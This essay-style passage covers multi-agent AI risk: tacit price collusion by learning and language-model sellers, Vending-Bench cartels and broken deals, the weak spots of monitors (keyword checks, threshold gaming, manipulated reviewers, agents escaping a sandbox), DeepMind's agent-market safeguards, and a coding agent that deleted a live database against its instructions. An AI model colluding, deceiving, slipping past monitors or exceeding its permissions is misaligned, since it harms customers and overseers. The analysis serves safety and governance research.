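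Critch developed the idea further with Stuart Russell in 2023. They imagined companies that automate their work and prefer to trade with each other because it is faster. Eventually, these companies form a "production web" that can keep running without human workers or customers and has no economic reason to protect people. A single trade might take less than a second while the web might take years to grow, so the time-scale criterion would apply differently to each.

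Another way to divide these risks is by the agents' goals. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) distinguishes three ways groups of AI agents can fail. In miscoordination, agents have compatible goals but fail to act together, like two drivers who swerve the same way while trying to avoid each other. In conflict, their goals differ and the result is worse than they could have achieved by cooperating. In collusion, they cooperate at the expense of someone else.

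This division doesn't depend on finding a culprit or measuring how long the cause lasted. The flash crash has elements of both miscoordination and conflict. Most traders presumably preferred an orderly market, but each had a reason to sell before the others. Gradual disempowerment is closer to conflict, because companies and governments that would all prefer to keep people in charge might give up human control to avoid losing to each other. But these competitors are mainly human institutions, so a division of failures among AI agents covers only part of the problem.

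The distinction is useful because the remedies can conflict. Sharing more information may help agents that fail to coordinate. Traders, for example, might have done better if they had known how few buyers were left. But preventing collusion may require limiting what agents share. OpenAI's agents became dangerous after they found a way to exchange messages, and companies whose selling agents can observe each other's prices may end up charging customers more.

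## Selling agents that keep prices high

Selling agents can keep prices high without exchanging messages, as long as each can see what the others charge. Suppose the online shop and a rival sell the same kettle, and each tells an agent to set its price to earn as much as possible over the long run. Each agent may keep its price high because it predicts that the other would respond to any cut by lowering its own price. Customers then overpay, even though the owners have never spoken and nobody has agreed to anything. Economists call this tacit collusion.

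### The arithmetic of undercutting

In each round, both agents choose a high or a low price. Their owners earn these profits:

| | Rival prices high | Rival prices low |
|---|---|---|
| **Shop prices high** | Shop 10, rival 10 | Shop 2, rival 14 |
| **Shop prices low** | Shop 14, rival 2 | Shop 6, rival 6 |

If they meet only once, the shop does better with a low price whatever the rival does. It earns 14 instead of 10 if the rival prices high, and 6 instead of 2 if the rival prices low. The same is true for the rival, so both price low and earn 6, and customers get cheap kettles.

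This can change if the sellers meet again and again. Let δ be the weight an agent gives to the next round, so that a profit of 10 in the next round counts as 10δ now, and the same profit a round later counts as 10δ². The weight is below 1 if the owner prefers to have money sooner or if the market might disappear. Suppose both agents start with high prices but switch to low prices for good as soon as either one undercuts. The shop's agent can then compare two plans:

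- Stay high: 10 + 10δ + 10δ² + … = 10/(1 − δ)
- Undercut now: 14 + 6δ + 6δ² + … = 14 + 6δ/(1 − δ)

Keeping the price high is at least as good as undercutting if 10/(1 − δ) ≥ 14 + 6δ/(1 − δ). Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 10 ≥ 14 − 8δ, so δ must be at least 0.5. Undercutting earns an extra 4 once and loses 4 in every later round. When δ is 0.5, the later losses are worth 4 today, the same as the gain. When δ is 0.9, keeping the price high is worth 100 and undercutting is worth 68.

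The threat is believable because, once both agents price low, either one would earn 2 instead of 6 if it raised its price alone.

If the punishment lasts only two rounds before both agents return to high prices, a weight of about 0.62 is enough to sustain those prices. Slow reactions make high prices harder to sustain. If the rival took an extra round to notice the cut, the shop would earn 14 twice, and the weight would have to be at least about 0.71 even with permanent punishment. Software that checks competitors' prices every few minutes removes most of this delay.

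The calculation shows that high prices can last, but not that agents will reach them. Low prices can also last, because when one agent always prices low, the other does best by pricing low too. Only experiments and market data can show which outcome is more likely.

### Learning programs and German petrol stations

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) let simple learning programs set prices in a simulated market. The programs used Q-learning, a method that tries out actions and keeps updating an estimate of each one's long-run reward. They consistently learned to charge above competitive prices without communicating. They punished price cuts for a limited time and then gradually returned to high prices, much like the sellers in the version with two low rounds. The result also held when the firms had different costs or their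 number changed.

Researchers dispute whether such programs really learn a strategy. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) summarises studies in which similar prices arose because the programs had not explored enough alternatives, and another in which the program's design determined whether prices were competitive. Q-learning also needs long, costly training, which makes it less practical for a real shop.

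German petrol stations provide evidence from a real market. Pricing software became widely available to them in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, inferred which stations had adopted it from sudden changes in how they set prices. They found that adoption raised margins, but only at stations with local competitors. If the software had simply helped stations set better prices, stations without competitors should have gained too.

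A 2020 working paper by Assad and colleagues found that in areas with exactly two stations, margins rose by 28% when both adopted the software but did not change when only one did. The margin is the difference between price and cost, so drivers' bills rose by a much smaller percentage. The study is good evidence that pricing software can weaken competition outside a laboratory. It can't show whether the programs punished price cuts, because the researchers couldn't observe the programs and had to infer which stations used them.

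### Language models as sellers

Language models can set prices without special training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two GPT-4 agents sell competing products for 300 rounds. Each agent could see both prices from the last 100 rounds, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written to itself. The researchers instructed each agent to maximise long-run profit, but did not mention collusion or say that its competitor was a computer. The agents could communicate only through their prices.

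The researchers tested two versions of the instructions in 21 runs each. One repeated that profit was important, while the other mentioned that charging less than the competitor usually increases sales. Both led to prices above the competitive level, at which neither seller could earn more in a single round by changing only its own price. The profit-focused version led to higher prices, and to profits close to what a single owner of both firms could have earned. A shopkeeper could easily choose between these wordings without realising that the choice affects customers.

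In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the profit-focused version with GPT-5.2, again in 21 runs. Each unit cost the seller 1.00:

| | Average price | Average profit per seller |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive level | 1.47 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4, instructions that mention undercutting | 1.69 | 28.6 |
| GPT-5.2, profit-focused instructions | 1.79 | 27.2 |
| Monopoly level | 1.92 | 33.8 |

The newer model also kept prices high, but its sellers earned less than half of the extra profit available to a monopoly. GPT-4 had earned more with the same instructions.

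The agents' notes suggested that they were trying to avoid price wars. To test whether this affected their prices, the researchers went back to early rounds, replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war and had it choose a price again. Across 3,024 trials, this raised its price slightly, by an average of 0.039, or about 5% of the monopoly markup. Sentences about undercutting lowered prices by almost the same amount.

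The agents behaved somewhat differently from the sellers in the arithmetic. With the profit-focused instructions, GPT-4 lowered its next price by only about 0.10 for each 1.00 that its competitor had cut, a far milder response than pricing low for good. In another 12 runs, the researchers used the undercutting version but told GPT-4 that earlier profits were better than later ones. Putting less weight on the future should make undercutting more attractive, yet the average price barely changed, from 1.689 to 1.685. The instruction did not specify a weight, so the weight may have stayed above the threshold, or GPT-4 may not have been making this calculation.

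### More sellers and different models

Real competitors may use models from different developers, so Lee tested markets with four sellers, using Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5 nano and a DeepSeek Flash model. These were the developers' cheapest models, with reasoning turned off or set to the minimum. Lee ran each of 11 combinations 20 times, with 200 rounds per run.

Four Claude sellers captured 79% of the extra profit that a monopoly could earn beyond what competing sellers would earn. Four Gemini sellers captured 72%, and four DeepSeek sellers captured 24%. Four GPT sellers earned less than they would have under competition, because in most runs their prices drifted so far above the monopoly level that many customers stopped buying.

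Using different models did not reliably protect customers. Two Gemini and two Claude sellers captured 92% of the extra profit, while sellers in a market with one of each kind captured only 2%. The differences between particular mixtures are uncertain because none remained statistically significant on Lee's main test after correcting for multiple comparisons.

Surprisingly, sellers rarely punished price cuts. After round 30, when a competitor newly undercut them, Gemini sellers lowered their own price in the next round only 22% of the time, and Claude sellers only 18%. When two Gemini sellers competed with two DeepSeek sellers, the DeepSeek sellers charged about six cents less and earned more. But prices stayed around 1.80, far above the competitive level of 1.33, and many sellers had stopped changing their prices. In four of the runs with only Gemini, all the sellers stayed at their opening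 price of 3.00, although this earned them less than half the competitive profit. High prices can therefore persist through inertia, even if nobody punishes a cut.

The number of sellers may matter more than the mix of agents. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), two patient language-model agents charged about 22% more than the competitive level. Three agents charged 36% more, four charged 11% more and five charged only 3% more. A language model competing with a Q-learning program did not reach sustained collusion within 1,000 rounds. But Lee's four Claude sellers charged about 44% more than the competitive level, so having four sellers does not guarantee low prices.

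### Vending machines that can email each other

In Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation by Andon Labs, selling agents can also make explicit deals. Each agent runs a vending machine at the same location for a simulated year. It buys stock, sets prices and can email its competitors. In July 2026, the competitors were Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. According to Inc. Russia, the agents knew they were writing to other AI systems, but not which models.

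Reece (2026) describes a simulation in which drinks cost the agents $1.50 a bottle, and one agent, Sol, proposed that nobody sell them for less than $2.15. As soon as the others agreed, Sol cut its price to $2.14. Opus's water sales fell to zero overnight, so it matched the new price the next day. Sol then complained to the simulation's management that Opus had broken the agreement and demanded a penalty.

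The profits at stake help explain why the deal failed. If the three machines had shared customers equally, a one-cent cut that won every customer would have nearly tripled Sol's profit on drinks. Opus matched the cut, which removed Sol's advantage but lowered the profit per bottle by only a cent. Such a mild response does little to discourage cheating, and a price war down to $1.60 would have been a much stronger deterrent.

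Opus proposed or joined price-fixing deals in all six runs. It broke 11 agreements, compared with two for Sol and one for Kimi. It also sold goods wholesale to competitors and offered discounts only to those that kept their retail prices at levels that suited Opus.

Claude Opus 4.6 formed a cartel in an early round, Futurism reported. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Opus 4.8 still took part in cartels, but less than earlier models. When Claude Fable 5 competed with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, it was the only model to initiate price collusion, according to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*. In four games described in Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), those three models did not collude, though all three deceived suppliers.

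The models changed from round to round, so the rounds don't strictly repeat one experiment. With four or six games in a round, chance could also explain some of the differences. The researchers acknowledged that the models knew they were in a simulation, and described the results more as observations than as a reliable comparison between models. The rounds do show that several recent models will propose or join price-fixing deals in this setting, and that newer models don't always do so.

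### Buying agents and the temptation to undercut

Most of the pricing experiments modeled customers with a fixed formula. Future customers may use their own agents, and how those agents choose between sellers will affect how much a seller can gain by undercutting competitors.

Suppose the buying agents rarely compare shops, so undercutting earns 12 in the first round instead of 14. High prices can then last if the weight is at least one third. If they compare every shop and undercutting earns 18, the weight must be at least two thirds. Good buying agents could therefore make tacit collusion harder, as long as sellers don't respond to each other even faster.

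Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) is an open-source simulation for studying customers' and businesses' agents together. The customers' agents search for businesses, ask them questions, sometimes negotiate, and pay. Because the customers and businesses are synthetic, researchers can measure how much both sides gain from a deal and how vulnerable the agents are to manipulation and bias.

Such weaknesses could also create a different kind of collusion. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes work by Affonso in which sellers and the platform they sell on independently learn strategies that together exploit shopping agents' biases. Customers lose even though the sellers and the platform never explicitly agree to cooperate. For example, if a shopping agent consistently preferred the first offer it received, sellers would have a reason to reply quickly instead of charging less.

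### What the 2025 defences would find

The shop's agent needs permission to set prices, so access control wouldn't stop it from choosing a high one. A sandbox wouldn't help either, because the agent has to sell in the real market. The owner could cap the price, but has little reason to set a cap that reduces profit.

A monitor reviewing one trajectory would see the agent check the rival's price, keep its own price unchanged and note that stable prices have been profitable. Many careful human managers do the same. To detect that the price was too high, the monitor would also need data on the shop's costs and on what customers would pay under competition.

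Reading the agent's reasoning may not solve the problem. In Lee's experiments, markets with only GPT sellers had the highest average price, but GPT's notes contained words such as "collude" or "collusion" in 0.1% of cases. DeepSeek's notes contained them in 34% of cases, even though markets with only DeepSeek sellers were fairly competitive. A monitor that searched the notes for these words would often flag the wrong sellers.

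Asking a model whether it would collude isn't reliable either. ChatGPT answered no when Fish and colleagues asked whether it would lead a seller to collude, but GPT-4 agents kept prices high in their experiments. Lee also describes an experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues in which outside enforcement reduced collusion but telling agents not to collude did not.

If two competing shops use the same developer's model, the developer could compare their records and might notice that each agent is waiting for the other to cut its price. But the developer would then have to decide what a fair price for a kettle is, and the two shops that benefit from the high price would be its paying customers. If the shops use models from different developers, neither developer has both shops' records.

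The defences would work much better against the deals in Vending-Bench Arena. Sol proposed a minimum price in an email, where a monitor watching only that agent could find it. The deal would be misuse if an owner had asked for it, and probably misalignment if the agent proposed it on its own. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 recognised that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, but later moved towards similar coordination. A monitor could block emails like Sol's, though agents that can't email may still keep prices high by watching each other.

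### One seller could end the high prices

If the kettle shop's agent permanently switched to the low price, the rival seller would follow and customers would stop overpaying. One change to one system would have prevented the harm, so on a literal reading of the counterfactual test, the harm is not structural.

But neither owner would gain from this change. At a weight of 0.9, the shop would give up a position worth 100 for one worth 68, and the rival faces the same choice. Kettle buyers have a reason to want the change, but they control neither agent. The agent that overloads the power line is an importantly different case, because the grid's operator would gladly have added a safety check. The counterfactual test's result does not depend on whether anyone able to make the change has a reason to do so.

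Lee's results complicate this answer. A cut of six cents did not end the high prices, so changing one seller helps only if the change is large enough. By Lee's figures, a seller that cut its price from 2.05 to 1.50 while three rivals stayed at 2.05 would serve about two thirds of all potential customers. Its profit would rise from 0.20 to 0.34 as long as the others did not respond. If rivals respond as rarely as they did in these experiments, an owner could gain from a large cut, and the high prices might last only because no agent has tried one. More capable agents might discover the cut, which would help customers, but they might also learn to punish rivals that make it.

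Hammond and colleagues divide cases by goals, which avoids this difficulty because the case would count as collusion whether or not one seller could end it. The time-scale criterion supports classifying it as structural harm, because high prices could last for years and give the authorities time to act. But the authorities must first notice that prices are too high, which is difficult if every seller raised them before anyone had a competitive price for comparison.

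### Simple markets, existing law and the size of the harm

Fish and colleagues acknowledge that their market leaves out many complications of real ones. New sellers can't enter, costs never change and the same few firms compete in every round. In a real market, a new shop with cheaper kettles could bring down high prices that look stable in the laboratory. The German petrol data are a partial answer to this objection, but they concern older software in a market where competitors can easily see each other's prices. Fish and colleagues report that Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace Xianyu have adopted generative AI for pricing, though this does not show that any of them charges collusive prices.

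Competition law already covers part of the problem. The email deals in Vending-Bench Arena look like ordinary price-fixing, and companies could hardly escape responsibility by having software do it for them. Fish and colleagues quote Daniel Glad, a US Justice Department official, as saying in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance". But the law generally requires an agreement, as Lee points out, and two agents that only watch each other's prices may never make one. Their owners may not know what the agents have learned to do.

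An authority would also find it hard to decide whom to punish. In Lee's mixed markets, Gemini tended to raise the overall price level, but its sellers earned less than the Claude or DeepSeek sellers that slightly undercut them. The seller leading prices upwards would therefore have gained relatively little, and the one that gained most might only have followed.

High kettle prices fall far short of the 2025 paper's definition of severe harm, so the plan would leave this case out however one applied the counterfactual test. Overcharging for food or medicine would be more serious, but none of the experiments shows AI sellers causing harm on that scale.

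The case is still useful as evidence of how programs that each work as intended can together harm other people. That also happened in the flash crash, but here nothing visibly goes wrong. The same could happen with things other than price. If customers care about fast delivery, two shops' agents might learn that neither gains by offering it first, because the other would immediately match the offer and both would have higher costs. A monitor on either agent would detect only a sensible decision to save money.

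## DeepMind researchers' proposals for markets of agents

A monitor on one shop's agent could not detect that kettle buyers were overpaying, but an organisation that ran the whole market could at least compare every seller's prices. Researchers at Google DeepMind have proposed markets for AI agents with safeguards of this kind built in. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) set out the general idea in September, five months after the company's safety plan appeared. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) followed in December with a list of defences. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) then described how agents could hire each other without losing track of who is responsible.

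All the authors work at Google DeepMind, and one also works at the University of Toronto. The papers are research proposals, not company policy. *Virtual Agent Economies* has a disclaimer that the opinions are personal, and the other two don't claim to state the company's position. None of the three reports an experiment.

### General ability spread over many agents

Under the 2025 plan, Google DeepMind looks for dangerous abilities in individual models. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev and colleagues argue that general ability might first appear in a network of agents, none of which is generally capable alone. They call this "patchwork AGI".

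Their example is a financial report. A coordinating agent asks a second agent to find news and company filings. A third extracts figures such as revenue from the filings, and a fourth writes and runs code to analyse the trends. The coordinator then combines the results into a report that none of the agents could have produced alone. If networks like this could handle enough kinds of work, they would amount to AGI, even though each developer had built only a specialised agent.

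The reasons for expecting this are mostly economic. The most capable models cost too much for most tasks, so businesses often choose cheaper ones that are good enough. This creates demand for specialists and for software that sends each task to the right one. Tomašev and colleagues think shared communication protocols may matter as much as the agents' skills, because an agent has to find a specialist and communicate with it before hiring it.

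They also point to gaps in what single models can do, but this part of their argument is now dated. They cite a 2025 finding that most models had a time horizon of less than three hours on software tasks. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. By May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gave a time horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. If single models keep improving this quickly, one may become generally capable before any network does.

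The coordinator is another weak point, because it may need broad abilities itself to divide up an unfamiliar task and recognise bad work. If it does, its developer could find much of the danger by testing it. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that a network might manage without a coordinator if agents could find each other and buy the skills they lack. The attack on Hugging Face only weakly supports this, because nearly all of the agents ran on the same model. It is better evidence that many cooperating agents can be powerful than that specialists can fill each other's gaps.

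If the hypothesis is right, several parts of the 2025 plan would be weaker. A developer could test each of the four agents in the example, find nothing dangerous and conclude that none could cause severe harm. Limiting access to the leading models would not help much, and a better coordinator could suddenly make the network more capable even while the models improved only gradually. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) takes up the hypothesis and describes a gap between verifying each agent and assuring the safety of the whole system. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from the Hugging Face attack.

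A patchwork AGI would be hard to recognise because there might be no clear moment when it arrived. Tomašev and colleagues suggest tracking the hardest tasks that groups of agents can complete and looking for stable clusters that exchange a lot of information. Clusters are hard to follow because agents are easy to copy, delete and restart. Tracking them would also require records from many owners, and an organised market is one way to get those records.

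### A market with controlled openings

*Virtual Agent Economies* uses the term "sandbox economy" for a set of linked digital markets where AI agents deal with each other. It may be planned or arise by itself, and it may be more or less closed off from the human economy. On the present course, Tomašev and colleagues expect an unplanned and almost completely open one. A crash as fast as the one in May 2010 could then spread to ordinary businesses and households.

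The researchers propose controlled connections between the market and the outside world, because agents in a completely closed market couldn't complete tasks such as booking a hotel. Agents would get outside data through approved services instead of browsing freely. A person would approve payments, messages and computer code before they took effect outside the market.

Agents might also use their own currency. In one example, two travellers' agents want the same holiday accommodation. One gives way and receives some of the currency, which it can spend later on a request that matters more to its user. If the currency crashed, limits on exchanging it for ordinary money could contain some of the damage.

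Giving every user the same starting budget could make the market fairer. The idea comes from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who proposed auctions after which nobody would prefer another person's purchases and remaining money to their own. However, a more capable agent may still get more for the same money. Tomašev and colleagues cite early research in which more capable assistants negotiated better deals for their users.

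*Distributional AGI Safety* proposes four layers of defence: the market's rules, minimum safety standards for each agent, active monitoring, and outside institutions such as courts and insurers. The 2025 plan's single-agent safeguards would therefore remain, but as a condition for entering the market.

Several layers help most if they fail in different ways. If each layer missed one harmful event in ten and the misses were unrelated, only one event in 10,000 would get past all four. But the trading agents, the AI systems that monitor them and the AI systems that judge disputes might all run on the same few models and share their weaknesses. *Intelligent AI Delegation* lists dependence on a few models among the threats to the whole market.

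### Identities, bonds and emergency stops

Every agent in the market, including those created by other agents, would have a digital identity that others can't forge, and the operator would link it to the agent's legal owner. After the attack on Hugging Face, the company could have used such a register to find out whom to contact, if the attackers had used their registered identities.

An agent's reputation could consist of signed certificates instead of a single score. For example, a marketplace could issue a certificate to a seller's agent after a successful sale. A later buyer could check that the signature is genuine, but would still have to decide whether to trust the marketplace. Agents with a weak record would face spending limits and closer supervision.

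Payment could be held in escrow until the work passes a check. Software can easily check whether a program passes its tests, but the market would probably need an AI judge to decide whether a written report meets its requirements, and agents might try to manipulate that judge. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want independent bodies to provide the judges and test them strictly.

For tasks with serious consequences, the agent would also have to deposit a bond, which it would lose if it behaved maliciously or negligently. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent could gain $400 by cheating and that the market catches one cheat in five. If the agent's owner keeps the $400 even when the agent is caught, the bond has to be at least $2,000 to offset that gain, because a one-in-five chance of losing $2,000 costs $400 on average. If the market caught half of all cheats, the bond would only have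 to be $800.

Reputation can replace part of the bond. If getting caught would also cost the owner $1,500 in future business, a $500 bond is enough even when the market catches only one cheat in five. Neither a bond nor a reputation can deter harm that the agent doesn't foresee, although the bond could help compensate the victim.

Other charges would make agents pay for harm they cause others. An agent that fills a shared database with repetitive material makes it slower and less accurate for other users. The market could charge a high fee for adding text that is 95% redundant and a low fee for adding new, verifiable information. A tiny charge on every interaction could discourage agents from flooding each other with offers, but it would also make honest negotiation more expensive.

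Circuit breakers would stop a cascade. They might respond to a sudden rise in transactions, or to one group of agents taking an unusually large share of the computing power. The market could first raise fees or slow the fastest agents, and in an emergency it could pause all non-essential activity until someone found the cause. Unlike the E-mini traders, however, agents that could also email each other might continue outside the market.

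Agents might also learn where the limits are and stay just below them. Tomašev and colleagues therefore recommend changing the triggers and keeping them secret, as financial auditors do with some of their checks. But honest businesses could not plan for a halt if they weren't allowed to know what triggers it.

*Virtual Agent Economies* proposes monitoring the whole market in stages, because people can't follow thousands of decisions a second. The second automated stage could freeze a payment or an account while it collected evidence. People would decide only the most complex, unfamiliar or serious cases.

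Overseers would also search the market's records for signs of collusion, such as circular payments. This might expose a cartel that shares its profits, but the sellers in most of the pricing experiments never exchanged money or messages.

Tomašev and colleagues suggest that a market of agents could be easier to govern than a single AGI, because agents' dealings with each other are more visible than the reasoning inside a model. That is plausible if the market records every deal. But OpenAI had its agents' messages and still did not act on them in time.

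If a group of agents causes harm, the researchers would treat the group as one legal entity, much like a company. But a company usually has assets and directors, while a group of agents may exist for only a few hours. Courts would therefore need a link between each agent and its owner to find someone who could pay.

### A hotel booking through three agents

*Intelligent AI Delegation* is about what happens when one agent passes part of its work to another. Its basic rule is that an agent should delegate a task only if someone can check the result. If the task is too vague to check, the agent splits it into smaller tasks.

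Suppose a traveller asks an AI travel agent to find a refundable hotel room in Lisbon. The travel agent hires a booking agent, which hires a payment agent. Each of the three agents belongs to a different company.

| Link | Permission granted | Who checks the work | Who answers for a loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traveller to travel agent | Book a refundable room for up to $600 | The traveller | The travel agent's owner |
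| Travel agent to booking agent | Reserve one room on fixed dates for up to $600 | The travel agent | The booking agent's owner |
| Booking agent to payment agent | Pay one named hotel $540, once | The booking agent | The payment agent's owner |

Each agent passes on only the authority the next one needs. Tomašev and colleagues suggest using digital tokens that an agent can add restrictions to before passing them on. The payment agent would never receive the traveller's email password or the full $600 budget. Someone who took control of that agent could at most use its token to pay $540 to the chosen hotel.

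Checking the work is harder because the travel agent has no contract with the payment agent and may not be able to inspect its records. So the booking agent checks the payment and sends the travel agent a signed report. The travel agent then has to judge whether the booking agent is good at checking, perhaps using a certificate from an outside auditor.

The signature proves who wrote the report and that nobody has altered it since, but the report can still be wrong. In a chain of three reports, each with an independent 95% chance of being accurate, all three are accurate about 86% of the time. For a chain of ten, this falls to about 60%.

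If the payment agent sends the $540 to the wrong hotel, the traveller claims the money from the travel agent's owner. That company claims it from the booking agent's owner, which claims it from the payment agent's owner. Each company remains liable even if its subcontractor made the mistake. The traveller has to deal with only one company, but if the booking agent's owner has gone bankrupt, the travel agent's owner bears the loss.

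*The Start Button Problem* (2025) contrasts two views of responsibility. In traditional delegation, responsibility for a task passes to whoever takes it on. In one account of AI agents, the person who delegates remains responsible for what the agent does. This arrangement combines the two views, since the booking company takes responsibility for its part of the work while the travel company remains answerable to the traveller for all of it.

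Tomašev and colleagues leave another gap by proposing that work should count as successful unless the client challenges it within a set period. The traveller might discover that the hotel has no reservation only on arrival, after that period has ended. The booking agent's reputation would still suffer, but the contract might no longer require anyone to return the money.

The chain can also fail without any agent exceeding its permissions. Suppose the traveller mentions that her flight lands at midnight, and the travel agent passes on only the date. The booking agent chooses a hotel whose reception closes at ten, and the payment agent pays the correct amount. Every signature is valid, yet the traveller can't get into her room. Tomašev and colleagues warn that small misunderstandings can spread this way when each agent accepts any request that isn't obviously wrong. They want agents to question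 requests that are permitted but ambiguous.

A criminal could exploit the same habit by dividing a harmful project into parts that each look innocent. An agent that receives only one part may have no way to tell that the project is harmful.

For long chains, the paper proposes "liability firebreaks", points where an agent must either accept full responsibility for everything that happens further along the chain or stop and ask the person for new authority. The travel company might accept the risk of a $540 payment but ask again before committing to a $20,000 group booking. If agents stopped too often, people would probably start approving their requests without reading them, as Anthropic's testers did.

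Existing protocols provide only some of this. According to Tomašev and colleagues, Google's payment protocol AP2 lets a person sign a spending limit, which would cap the traveller's loss. But it has no built-in way to hold the money until the hotel confirms the booking, or to recover it afterwards. Google's A2A protocol, which agents use to communicate, accepts a task marked as completed without requiring further proof.

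### Early evidence on reputation

Most of these mechanisms are still only proposals, and Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that many still need to be developed. However, a public system for identity and reputation has been running since January 2026. It follows ERC-8004, a proposed standard for registering AI agents on a blockchain, a shared record that no single organisation controls. One registry contains identities, another contains ratings and a third is for independent checks of agents' work.

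The ratings have proved easy to fake. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) examined the system on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026. The researchers removed ratings that appeared to come from Sybil attacks, in which one person creates many false identities. This left 15.8% of rated agents on Ethereum, 77.9% on BNB Smart Chain and 86.8% on Base without any valid rating.

In further results from this research, *AgentValve* (2026) reports that more than 98% of the ratings included neither a declared proof of payment nor a link to a task, so a reader couldn't tell whether the reviewer had ever used the agent. On each blockchain, a single top rating could lift the median rated agent above a typical trust threshold of 90 points. The third registry might have helped, but *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (2026) found that it did not yet contain a meaningful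 number of checks.

These findings count against reputation systems that anyone can join under any name. They are weaker evidence against the DeepMind researchers' design, which requires a verified legal owner. Someone might still register many companies under that design. A genuine record can also mislead, for example if an agent accepts only easy tasks, or if a competitor hires it and falsely reports that it failed.

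Cheap identities also weaken the threat of losing a good reputation. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) makes this argument in economic terms, reasoning that an agent protects its reputation only while future business is worth more than what it could gain by cheating now. In the earlier calculation, a reputation worth $1,500 reduced the necessary bond to $500. If the owner could buy a new identity with an equally good record for $50, losing the old one would cost only $50, and the necessary bond would rise to $1,950.

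*AgentValve* proposes limiting what false identities can gain, without trying to find them all. In its design, honest agents extend only a limited amount of trust to any part of the network, and an attacker can't increase it by adding more false identities there. *Virtual Agent Economies* instead suggests proof that a real and unique person controls an account, for instance through an iris scan. This could stop one person from claiming several starting budgets, but it wouldn't show that their agent is honest.

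Simulations could test such rules before anyone's money is at risk. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) describes a simulated market in which sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers discover it only after paying. Researchers can change the market's rules while keeping its other basic features fixed and see how the sellers' honesty changes.

### Running the market and persuading owners to join

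The papers leave open who would run the market, and they differ on how centralised it should be. *Distributional AGI Safety* calls for a central directory of agents. *Intelligent AI Delegation* argues that central registries probably won't work at large scale and prefers many separate hubs where agents bid for tasks. Separate hubs would make it harder for one organisation to abuse its power, but also harder to stop a cascade or notice a patchwork AGI that spans several hubs.

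Whoever controlled the market's central parts could freeze accounts or exclude competitors, which would give them great power over the agents' owners. Tomašev and colleagues recognise that powerful people, or even a patchwork AGI, might take over these controls and turn them against the market's users. They recommend several independent overseers and competing private auditors licensed by governments. This spreads the power, but auditors who rely on business from the companies they inspect may be reluctant to fail them.

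Owners would also need a reason to join. Safety checks cost money and take time, so a careful agent may lose business to a reckless one. In experiments with *Magentic Marketplace*, Microsoft's simulated market, every model tested strongly favoured the first offer it received, so speed gave sellers 10 to 30 times as much advantage as quality did. A seller that paused for a safety check could lose a customer even if its offer was better.

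Tomašev and colleagues hope that customers will pay more for agents with a safety certificate and that insurers will charge less to cover them. For this to work, customers must consider the certificate and insurers must estimate the risk, which is difficult for new kinds of agents. Governments could also set minimum checks for payments and health data, or make it illegal to deal with unregistered agents. Such laws would be more reliable than a price premium, but reckless agent owners could move to countries without them.

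Owners who want a closed market can't create one alone. Tomašev and colleagues describe a market's openness as the result of many separate choices, so changing it requires people to coordinate. An agent that stays inside a closed market while others use the open internet will find fewer hotels and fewer customers.

Any opening that makes a market of agents useful also gives a dangerous agent a possible way out, which *Distributional AGI Safety* calls the "leakage problem". Human approval may not solve it, because a highly capable system could manipulate the reviewers or send more requests than they can examine. OpenAI's agents escaped from an environment that was supposed to have no internet access, and a market may be harder to contain because it has to let some things through.

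Tomašev and colleagues recommend starting with supervised trials on narrow tasks, such as managing a university campus's energy grid or a city's delivery vehicles. A university could require every agent on its grid to follow the rules, but a traveller's agent deals with independent hotels in many countries, and no one can make them all use the same market.

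## The 2026 policy paper on agent security and Google's commitments

Governments can set rules for every agent in their country, including those whose owners would not join a market. In June 2026, Google DeepMind addressed governments in a policy paper, *Three Layers of Agent Security*. Shah and Flynn announced it together with the company's AI Control Roadmap and described it as a technical framework for policymakers. The paper covers the security of individual agents, of systems of interacting agents, and of the wider ecosystem, where it aims to support cyber defenders and make society more resilient.

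Much of this continues the 2025 plan, which already treated an agent as an untrusted insider and proposed using AI to fix software vulnerabilities in critical infrastructure. The main change is the part on interacting agents, because Shah and colleagues had put harms from multi-agent dynamics out of scope fourteen months earlier.

### Firm advice for single agents

The blog post *From I Ask You Answer to I Say You Do* (2026) reports that the 35-page paper uses firm words such as "should" and "must" in its advice on single agents. Under this advice, organisations should give each agent revocable credentials, follow a secure development checklist, and have a second AI model review the agent's reasoning. Any company that runs agents, including the online shop, could do this.

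The post illustrates the need with an accident at PocketOS in April 2026. A coding agent deleted the company's live database and all its backups in nine seconds, although its instructions forbade destructive actions. It used a credential unrelated to its task. Better-worded instructions might also have failed, but the database would probably have survived if the credential had worked only for its intended purpose.

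Google's clearest commitments concern single agents. Shah and Flynn write that Google constantly measures how much of its internal agents' activity it monitors, what share of misaligned behaviour it catches and how quickly it responds. These measures are useful, but the announcement gives no figures for them and sets no minimum.

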